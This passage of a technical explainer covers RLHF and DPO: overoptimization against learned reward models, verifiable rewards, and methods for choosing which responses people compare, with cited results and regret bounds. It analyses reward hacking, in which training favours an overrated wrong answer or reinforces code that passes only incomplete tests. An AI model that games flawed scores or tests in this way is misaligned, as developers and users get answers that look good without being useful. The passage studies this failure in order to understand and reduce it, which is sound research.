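This method, direct preference optimization (DPO), fits the language model to the comparisons as if it were a reward model, with $u$ as its implicit reward. In the router example with β = 0.2, the implicit rewards are 0.16 for A, 0.06 for B and −0.24 for C. The reward for A is 0.1 above B's, and B's is 0.3 above C's, the same gaps as in the original scores. DPO is much simpler to run because it needs no separate reward model and generates no responses during training.

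The loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other. If the preferred response falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and the rejected one from 0.3 to 0.05, the loss still decreases. The lost probability of 0.35 must go to other responses, which people may never have compared. *From r to Q* reports that implicit rewards decline during training, depending on the reference policy.

DPO's derivation treats a whole response as one arm. *From r to Q\** shows that it also works token by token. The reward for each token then includes the value of the text before it minus the value of the text after it. Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text, so the intermediate values cancel when the rewards of a response are summed. Only the value of the prompt remains, and it is the same for the two responses being compared.

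The cancellation fails when the next state is partly random. Suppose an agent restarts a router in two episodes, and by chance the restart works in one and fails in the other. People prefer the episode in which it worked. The restart command has the same probability in both, so DPO attributes the difference to the later commands. It then makes the agent less likely to repeat what it did after the failure, even if that was the best recovery. To correct this, the loss would need an extra term for luck, which the policy's probabilities do not contain.

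### When higher scores mean worse answers

Suppose the reference policy also gives a fourth answer, D, once in 1,000 responses. D confidently tells the user to buy a new router, and it helps only 10% of users. The comparisons included no answer like D, and the reward model scores it at 0.95. The scores of A, B and C are still correct, and C's reference probability falls slightly to make room for D.

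| β | KL divergence | Probability of D | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.1% | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.8% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 3.7% | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 0.05 | 2.6 | 38% | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 0.02 | 6.9 | 99.9% | 0.95 | 0.10 |

As the penalty weakens, the score keeps rising, while the true reward rises at first and then collapses, which is called overoptimization. Training selects for high scores, so it favors responses whose scores are too high. A test of the reward model on ordinary responses would probably miss the problem, because D hardly ever appears among them. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the worst of three outputs appears 2% of the time and has the highest score.

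The KL penalty slows the move toward D only because D is rare, so it would slow the move toward a rare, excellent answer just as much. Pessimistic methods target the cause more directly by subtracting a penalty when a score is uncertain.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of overoptimization. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true rewards. This model labeled 100,000 comparisons, and they used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against the smaller models with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

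Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in true reward closely followed

$$d\,(a - b\,d) \quad\text{for best-of-}n, \qquad d\,(a - b\ln d) \quad\text{for reinforcement learning},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the reward model. Under the first formula, the gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Under the second, the KL divergence has to grow about 7.4 times from the peak before the gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

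Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the training than a smaller one, and its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty did not improve the true reward reached at a given KL divergence from the starting policy. It had the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

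Random error alone does not explain the decline. If each score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true reward, half of any increase in score is real on average, so choosing higher scores improves the true reward less than expected but never lowers it. For the true reward to fall, the errors have to be especially large among the highest-scoring responses, as with D.

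Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the safe distance depends on the number of comparisons. They prove that with $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $\kappa$, the expected gain in true reward is at most

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{\kappa,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and $p$ is the fraction of all responses that suit a given prompt. The proof assumes independent, normally distributed rewards. $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $m$ such responses is only about $s\sqrt{2\ln m}$ above the average. Beyond a KL divergence of roughly $\ln(pM)$, the comparisons can't support any further gain, and moving further only adds risk.

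Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label $M$ comparisons, with $M$ between 600 and 300,000, and smaller models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them. They then measured the best true reward each smaller model could reach on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each. For the smallest model, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. A curve in $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the results are stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. Increasing $M$ five hundredfold, from 600 to 300,000, raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only about 40%.

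The pattern held when they reweighted the sampled responses by the exponential formula for the optimal policy, and when random noise flipped a third of the labels. But they trained no language model and used no human judgments. A trained policy can also produce responses that do not appear among 8,192 samples from the reference policy.

DPO is also subject to overoptimization, even though it has no separate reward model, because its implicit rewards come from the same limited comparisons. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), they found the same pattern as in RLHF, sometimes before training had completed one pass through the data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports this pattern in RLHF, DPO and methods that only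 select among finished responses.

### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, developers don't need a learned reward. A program can compare the model's answer to a math problem with the known solution, or run the model's code on a set of tests, and return 1 or 0. Lambert calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and lists it as a training stage separate from RLHF.

Suppose a test bench could apply each answer's instructions to a faulty router and check the connection. Training would then be a bandit problem with observed rewards again. The policy might still produce D at first, but the bench would return 0 most of the time, and training would make D rarer. The more often the policy produced a bad answer, the more evidence there would be that the answer was bad.

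The same training methods work with both learned and checkable rewards. However, Lambert notes that KL penalties have become less common with the move to checkable rewards, and that many projects turn them off. This is reasonable if the penalty's main purpose is to guard against wrong scores, since a reliable checker produces fewer wrong scores for the model to exploit.

Exploration then becomes more important. If all the responses in a group fail, they all score 0, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. A policy that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail every attempt in about 85% of groups of 16 and about 53% of groups of 64. If the policy never solves the problem, more attempts won't help, just as greedy choice never finds the best arm if it has stopped trying it.

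The choice of advantage also affects how much the policy learns from hard problems. If one of 16 attempts succeeds, GRPO gives that success an advantage of about 3.9, compared with 1 for each success when half succeed. Without the division by the standard deviation, these advantages would be 0.94 and 0.5. Lambert describes this as a trade-off. The division gives extra weight to problems that are almost always or almost never solved, but a single success on a hard problem may be exactly what the policy should learn from.

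A checkable reward can be wrong when the check is incomplete. Code that returns the right output for the two test cases but fails on every other input still gets a reward of 1, and training will reinforce it. Rerunning the tests does not help, because the code will pass again. The developers have to write better tests, just as they would have to collect new comparisons to correct a reward model's score for D.

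## Choosing which responses people compare next

In the last section, the reward model gave far too high a score to D, the answer that tells users to buy a new router. The score will stay wrong until people compare D with something. In RLHF, the developers decide when people next compare responses and which responses they compare.

### A fixed dataset, repeated rounds and chosen pairs

Developers collect comparisons in three main ways.

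- **One fixed dataset.** They sample responses from the reference policy, have people compare them once, and do all the training afterwards.
- **Repeated rounds.** After training, they sample new pairs from the current policy, add people's judgments to the old ones, and train again.
- **Chosen pairs.** They generate more responses than people can compare and pick the pairs that should teach the reward model most.

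A fixed dataset allows no exploration, which is the biggest difference from the bandit problem. A bonus for uncertainty makes sense only if people will make new judgments.

Repeated rounds correct scores that are too high, because training makes an overrated response more common and people soon see it. D appears in the following shares of random pairs under the reference policy and the trained policies from the last section.

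| Policy that supplies both responses | Pairs that contain D |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.2% |
| Trained with β = 0.1 | 7% |
| Trained with β = 0.05 | 62% |

A score that is too low, by contrast, makes its own correction less likely. Suppose the reference policy also gives a fifth answer, E, once in 1,000 responses. E helps 90% of users, but nobody has compared it with anything, and the reward model scores it at 0.3. After training with β = 0.1, the policy gives E only about once in 18,000 responses, so people have fewer chances to compare it with other answers. A greedy bandit learner has the same problem when it drops a good arm after one failure.

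*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) calls this passive exploration because it relies entirely on the policy's own randomness. The paper cites a result that the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with 1/β. The formula for the optimal policy shows why. If one response has a reward of 1 and all others have 0, the optimal policy gives that response half the probability even when the reference policy gives it only about $e^{-1/\beta}$, which is 1 in 22,000 for β = 0.1 and 1 in 485 million for β = 0.05. The policy has to produce the response by chance before anyone can find out that it is good.

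### Which pair to ask about

Regret during collection is a poor guide for choosing pairs, because bad responses do little harm when only raters read them. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) also note in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* that comparing two excellent but nearly identical responses gives little information. They instead measure simple regret on the prompt where it is largest.

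Scheid and colleagues' method chooses all the pairs in advance. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and it divides the comparisons among the available pairs so that no direction in the features stays much more uncertain than the others. Suppose some pairs of router answers differ only in their number of steps, and others differ only in politeness, by the same amount. Given a hundred comparisons, the method would use 50 on each kind of pair, because comparing only the first kind would give no information about the weight on politeness. Scheid and colleagues proved that the method's simple regret is as low as possible in the worst case, apart from constants and logarithms. The developers can send out every pair at once, which suits the way labeling companies work. But the method cannot concentrate on responses that turn out to be good, and it chooses only among responses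 that already exist.

Methods that choose comparisons as they go need an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. A common approach is to train several reward models from different random starting points and use their disagreement as the estimate. Suppose three such models give these scores.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Model 2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
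| Model 3 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Three rules for choosing the next pair then work as follows.

- **Optimism**, the idea behind UCB1, adds a bonus for disagreement to each answer's average score. With a bonus of one standard deviation, D rises from 0.5 to 1.8 and A from 1.1 to 1.2, so people compare D with A.
- **Double Thompson sampling** draws one of the models at random and takes the answer it scores highest, then draws again for the opponent. Models 1 and 3 would give D against A, and models 1 and 2 would give D against B.
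- **Largest disagreement** converts the scores into winning probabilities and picks the pair on which they vary most. The models put B's chance against D at 21%, 89% and 60%, a wider spread than for any other pair.

If people prefer B to D, the comparison mostly changes model 1, which was wrong. The push is 0.79 for model 1 and 0.11 for model 2.

The average prediction for B against D is 57%. All three models might also predict 57% for some other pair because people are divided about it, and another judgment of that pair would add little. A single reward model returns 57% in both cases, so its prediction doesn't distinguish between them.

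### Asking only when the model is uncertain

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, nevertheless got useful results from a single model. They adapted direct preference optimization (DPO). For each pair of responses, their method does the following:

1. Compute the difference between the two implicit rewards, which come from the policy's own probabilities.
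2. If the difference is below a threshold, ask for a person's preference.
3. If it is above the threshold, take the higher-scoring response as the winner without asking.
4. Train on the pair either way.

They used a threshold of 1.5, so the method requests a label whenever the response more likely to win has a predicted chance of winning below 82%. They tested it on a language model with 7 billion parameters and a dataset of about 62,000 labeled pairs, and counted how many labels each method looked up. The scores below are averages over six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

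| Method | Labels used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| DPO on the whole dataset | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| Active queries | 32,000 | 59.01 |
| Active queries, discarding confident pairs | 38,000 to 43,000 | 58.44 to 58.50 |

Active queries beat ordinary DPO with about half the labels. However, ordinary DPO also lost almost nothing when it stopped at 35,700 labels, so most of the saving didn't require choosing which pairs to label. Discarding the pairs the model was confident about did slightly worse than stopping early. The improvement came from training on the model's own predicted labels, and it was uneven. Compared with full DPO, the truthfulness score rose from 41.9 to 45.5, while the mathematics and general knowledge scores each fell by more than a point.

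Ji and colleagues also proved a limit on the number of questions for a simplified version of their method. If the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features and the best response to every prompt beats the others by at least $\Delta$, the number of questions is at most of order $d^2/\Delta^2$, however long the run. But the developer has to know $\Delta$, and Scheid and colleagues observe that the gap in reward between two language model responses can be arbitrarily small. The guarantee also does not cover the version that Ji and colleagues tested on a language model.

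### A tenfold saving with simulated raters

The largest saving so far comes from a Google DeepMind experiment. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro took the place of human raters, drawing each preference at random from its Bradley–Terry probabilities. Their exploring method repeats these steps:

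1. For each of 64 prompts, sample 16 responses from the current policy.
2. Score them with 100 small networks, called heads, which share one large network. Each head combines a trained part with a random part that never changes, so that the heads keep disagreeing where there are few data.
3. Among the 120 possible pairs for each prompt, pick the one whose predicted winner the heads disagree about most.
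4. Collect the 64 preferences, update the reward model and the heads, and adjust the policy.

The exploring method was compared with a fixed dataset, with rounds of 25,600 comparisons that each ended in complete retraining, and with an online method that also updated after every batch but picked its pairs at random. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the exploring method matched what the fixed dataset achieved with 200,000. Curves fitted to the results project a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons, but the largest run had 200,000.

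Deliberate exploration accounts for only part of the tenfold saving, since the two other ways of collecting new comparisons also did much better than the fixed dataset. The online method also needed an unrelated fix, a small positive constant added to every training signal. Without it, the policy improved for a while and then collapsed. The simulated raters followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the same simulator judged the final policies, so the experiment doesn't test how well the method works with people who are inconsistent or have cyclic preferences.

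### Why good bandit methods can choose poor training pairs

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested dueling bandit methods for building training data. For each prompt, 30 language models from 12 families each wrote a response, a selection method picked two of the responses, and a large language model judged which was better. They then used the resulting pairs to train a language model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows each model's gain over the starting model, averaged over four benchmarks for the language model and measured on RewardBench 2 for the reward model.

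| How the method picks a pair | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain winner | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Best of one random draw, worst of another | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest optimistic difference | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Always a large and a small Qwen model, no judge | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Double Thompson sampling did worse than random choice on both measures. It found strong responses and then paired them with each other. A dueling method that keeps regret low increasingly compares the best arm with itself, which gives no information. The two methods designed to pick responses that differ greatly in quality did far better. With 5,000 to 10,000 pairs, they produced better language models than random choice did with 60,000.

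This seems to contradict the active-query method, which asks people only about pairs with small predicted differences. The last row of the table suggests an explanation. The rule in that row used no judgments and always treated the larger Qwen model's response as the winner, yet it gave the best result for DPO. A pair with a large difference is a good training example because the policy can learn what to move toward and away from, but its winner is easy to predict. The active-query method also trains on such pairs, without asking people to label them. Developers who want to use DPO may therefore gain more from pairs with large differences than from pairs whose labels would be most informative. However, the rule with no judge produced the weakest reward model and lost much of its advantage with two other training methods.

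Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no such gain when both responses came from the model in training. They repeatedly trained models with up to 7 billion parameters by DPO on fresh pairs, comparing random selection with a method that prioritized prompts on which the policy's responses were most varied, and then pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. With Qwen3-1.7B, this method gave no significant advantage under any of the three judges, and each cycle of choosing pairs and updating took about 20 times as long as with random pairs. The same pattern held for a 7-billion-parameter model with GPT-5 models as judges.

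The supply of responses probably explains part of the difference. Responses from thirty models of very different sizes vary much more than samples from one small model. Both methods in *Random Is Hard to Beat* also used fresh responses, so the experiment is not evidence against the advantage of repeated collection over a fixed dataset. Unlike the Google DeepMind method, the paper's selection rule did not measure disagreement between reward models. For small models and ordinary prompts, random pairs from the current policy are a sensible default. More elaborate selection is easier to justify when each judgment is expensive, as with expert raters, or when the responses vary widely.

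### Making the policy write unusual responses

All these methods choose among responses that a model has already written. If the policy produces E once in 18,000 responses, E will be among 16 samples less than once in 1,000 prompts, and no rule for picking pairs can select it when it isn't there. The policy has to change so that it produces such responses more often.

Optimistic methods try to raise the scores of responses nobody has compared by adding a bonus when they fit the reward model. The scores still have to match the comparisons, but the bonus is larger when they would allow some policy to achieve a high KL-penalized reward. Li and colleagues proved that under the usual KL penalty this bonus has no effect on the policy. Comparisons determine scores only up to a constant, so the fit can increase the bonus by adding the same amount to every response's score. Under several other penalties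 the result is worse, because the bonus favors responses that the reference policy already gives often.

Their own bonus depends on the reference policy and more strongly favors responses that the reference policy seldom produces. In their experiments, the trained policies did sample more of these responses, and they generally did better than policies trained with passive exploration. The method uses rarity as a substitute for uncertainty, which takes little compute but is imprecise. For example, nearly all rare responses to a router question are nonsense, which is clear without asking people to read them.

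A simpler remedy is to explore at random for a while and then stop. Lu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback*, do this for a related problem, choosing which of several language models should answer each prompt. Their method starts with epsilon-greedy choices and then switches to using its estimates. They prove that its average loss per round falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. Random exploration works for a short list of models, but a single response chosen uniformly at random would again be nonsense.

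### Whether the KL penalty explores enough

Theorists mainly disagree about how much deliberate exploration a KL-penalized learner needs. The penalty keeps the policy random, so the learner keeps trying other arms even without an exploration bonus. Suppose answer A fails with its first user, so its average is 0, while the averages for B and C are correct at 0.6 and 0.3. The reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and η is 1/β.

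| β | η | How often the policy shows A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | about once in 42 rounds |
| 0.05 | 20 | about once in 245,000 rounds |
| 0.02 | 50 | practically never |

The strongest of these penalties soon leads the system to show A again, which reveals the mistake, but the weakest leaves it no more likely to return to A than an ordinary greedy learner.

Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, turn this into a general result. In their version for comparisons, the learner fits a reward model to everything collected so far and computes the policy that would be optimal if that model were right. It draws one response from this policy and the other from the reference policy, and asks which is better. There is no bonus for uncertainty. Regret here compares the learner's KL-penalized reward with the highest achievable one, and counts only the response from the learner's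 own policy. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and follow the Bradley–Terry model, the regret is at most of order

$$\eta\, e^{2\eta}\, \log T\, \log\frac{NT}{\delta},$$

where $N$ is the number of reward functions the learner considers and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails.

The factor $e^{2\eta}$ bounds the ratio between the probabilities that any two of the learner's policies give the same response. Each policy is the reference policy reweighted by $e^{\eta r}$. Changing the estimated rewards can change a response's weight by a factor of at most $e^\eta$, and can change the sum that normalizes the probabilities by at most another $e^\eta$. Every earlier policy therefore gave each response at least $e^{-2\eta}$ times its current probability, so the old data cover the current policy's responses. The bound does not depend on the number of possible responses. The factor is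 about 7 at η = 1, but 22,000 at η = 5 and 485 million at η = 10.

Methods that add an optimistic bonus avoid this factor. Their regret is at most of order

$$\min\left\{\eta\, d,\ \sqrt{dT}\right\},$$

apart from logarithms, where $d$ is the eluder dimension. This is roughly the number of times a new response can still surprise a learner that has fitted all the earlier ones, and it can be very large for flexible models. The greedy bound is lower when $e^{2\eta}\log T$ is less than $d$. In a run of 10,000 rounds, that requires $d$ to exceed about 70 at η = 1 and about 200,000 at η = 5, leaving out constants.

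These guarantees are upper limits on regret, and a method can do much better in practice. Wang and colleagues simulated a problem with three contexts, three arms and numerical rewards over 5,000 rounds, with η from 0.5 to 2,000. Greedy sampling had substantially lower regret than the optimistic method for small and moderate η, including values at which greedy sampling's guarantee is useless. At large η, greedy sampling tended to keep choosing inferior arms, and the optimistic method had lower regret.

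*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar guarantee for greedy sampling with any strongly convex penalty, not just the KL penalty. A strongly convex penalty curves upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere. The result also allows cyclic preferences, but it assumes that the available responses cover every direction in the features.

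### How regret grows under the penalty

In *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) worked out what any method can achieve when K arms return numerical rewards. Their method averages each arm's rewards, adds a UCB bonus, limits the result to between 0 and 1, and samples from the policy that would be optimal if those optimistic scores were the true rewards. They call it KL-UCB, but it is different from the older method of that name.

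| Penalty | Guaranteed regret of KL-UCB | Limit for every method on the hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, η below $\sqrt{T/K}$ | $\eta K\log^2 T$ | $\eta K\log T$ |
| Weak, η above $\sqrt{T/K}$ | $\sqrt{KT\log T}$ | $\sqrt{KT}$ |

The entries omit constants and some other logarithmic factors. The logarithm in the strong-penalty limit flattens out as η approaches the boundary, which is at η ≈ 58 (β ≈ 0.017) for three arms and 10,000 rounds.

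The difference comes from how the loss depends on errors in the estimated rewards. With two equally good answers, an even reference policy and β = 0.2, a learner that misjudges the difference in rewards by 0.1 loses about 0.006 a round on the penalized objective. If it misjudges the difference by 0.05, it loses about 0.0015, a quarter as much, because a smaller error also moves the policy less. After $t$ rounds the error is of order $1/\sqrt t$, so the loss is of order $1/t$ and the total over $T$ rounds grows with $\log T$. When the penalty is weak, a small error can move nearly all the probability to the wrong arm. The loss is then proportional to the error, and the total grows with $\sqrt T$.

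In simulations with four arms and a million rounds, Ji and colleagues found that the highest regret over a range of gaps grew like $\sqrt T$ when there was no penalty. With a penalty, its growth slowed over time, and more so for stronger penalties.

### Low penalized regret with low reward

Penalized regret can grow slowly even when a system earns much less reward than the best arm would, because it compares the system with the best policy under the penalty, and that policy may itself earn much less. In the router example with β = 0.2, the best policy under the penalty averages 0.60, whereas always choosing A averages 0.70. A system that used that policy from the beginning would have no penalized regret, but its ordinary regret would be about 1,000 over 10,000 rounds, which is above UCB1's guaranteed limit of roughly 920.

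For example, under an extreme penalty of β = 10, a system that learned nothing and kept using the reference policy would lose only about 0.0015 a round on the penalized objective, but 0.23 a round in helpful answers.

Ji and colleagues make the same point in a remark, so a logarithmic bound is not evidence that RLHF is easier than the bandit problem. Including the penalty in the definition of success removes part of the difficulty. That definition suits developers who want varied answers or want to keep other abilities of the reference policy. If developers use the penalty only because they distrust the reward model, good exploration should make the model's scores more reliable, which would let them weaken the penalty. But greedy sampling stops exploring when the penalty is weaker.

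### Signs of poor collection

Pairs of nearly identical responses are the easiest fault to see. In an example from Asghari and colleagues, a prompt asks for the sentiment of a remark about drinking water. The pair with the least disagreement among the heads was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." A preference within the first pair can only be about wording. Symptoms of this problem include raters who often report no preference and reward models whose predictions already agree on nearly every pair. The problem tends to grow as training makes the policy less random. If the policy gives response A 99% of the time, about 98% of random pairs compare A with itself.

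Comparisons between a policy's own responses don't include good responses that the policy never samples. Every measure computed from those comparisons, including the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs, can therefore be excellent even when the policy misses better responses. To find these gaps, developers have to collect responses from other sources, such as other language models or people, and have raters compare them with the policy's own. If the outside responses often win, the policy is missing good responses, and the probability it assigns to a winning response shows whether more sampling could have found it. A response with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 samples, but only a 1.6% chance in 16.

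A rising win rate doesn't prove that the collection method is good either. When Oh and colleagues used a weak reward model both to choose winners and to measure progress, some policies won more than 90% of comparisons with the starting model while their accuracy on standard tests fell by more than 10%. Repeating a run can reveal a fragile setup. With random selection, the small Gemma-2B model lost about 10 to 12% of its accuracy on average under two of the judges, and results varied so much between runs that some must have collapsed while others were fine. Active selection prevented nearly all of that loss, which was its clearest benefit in the study.
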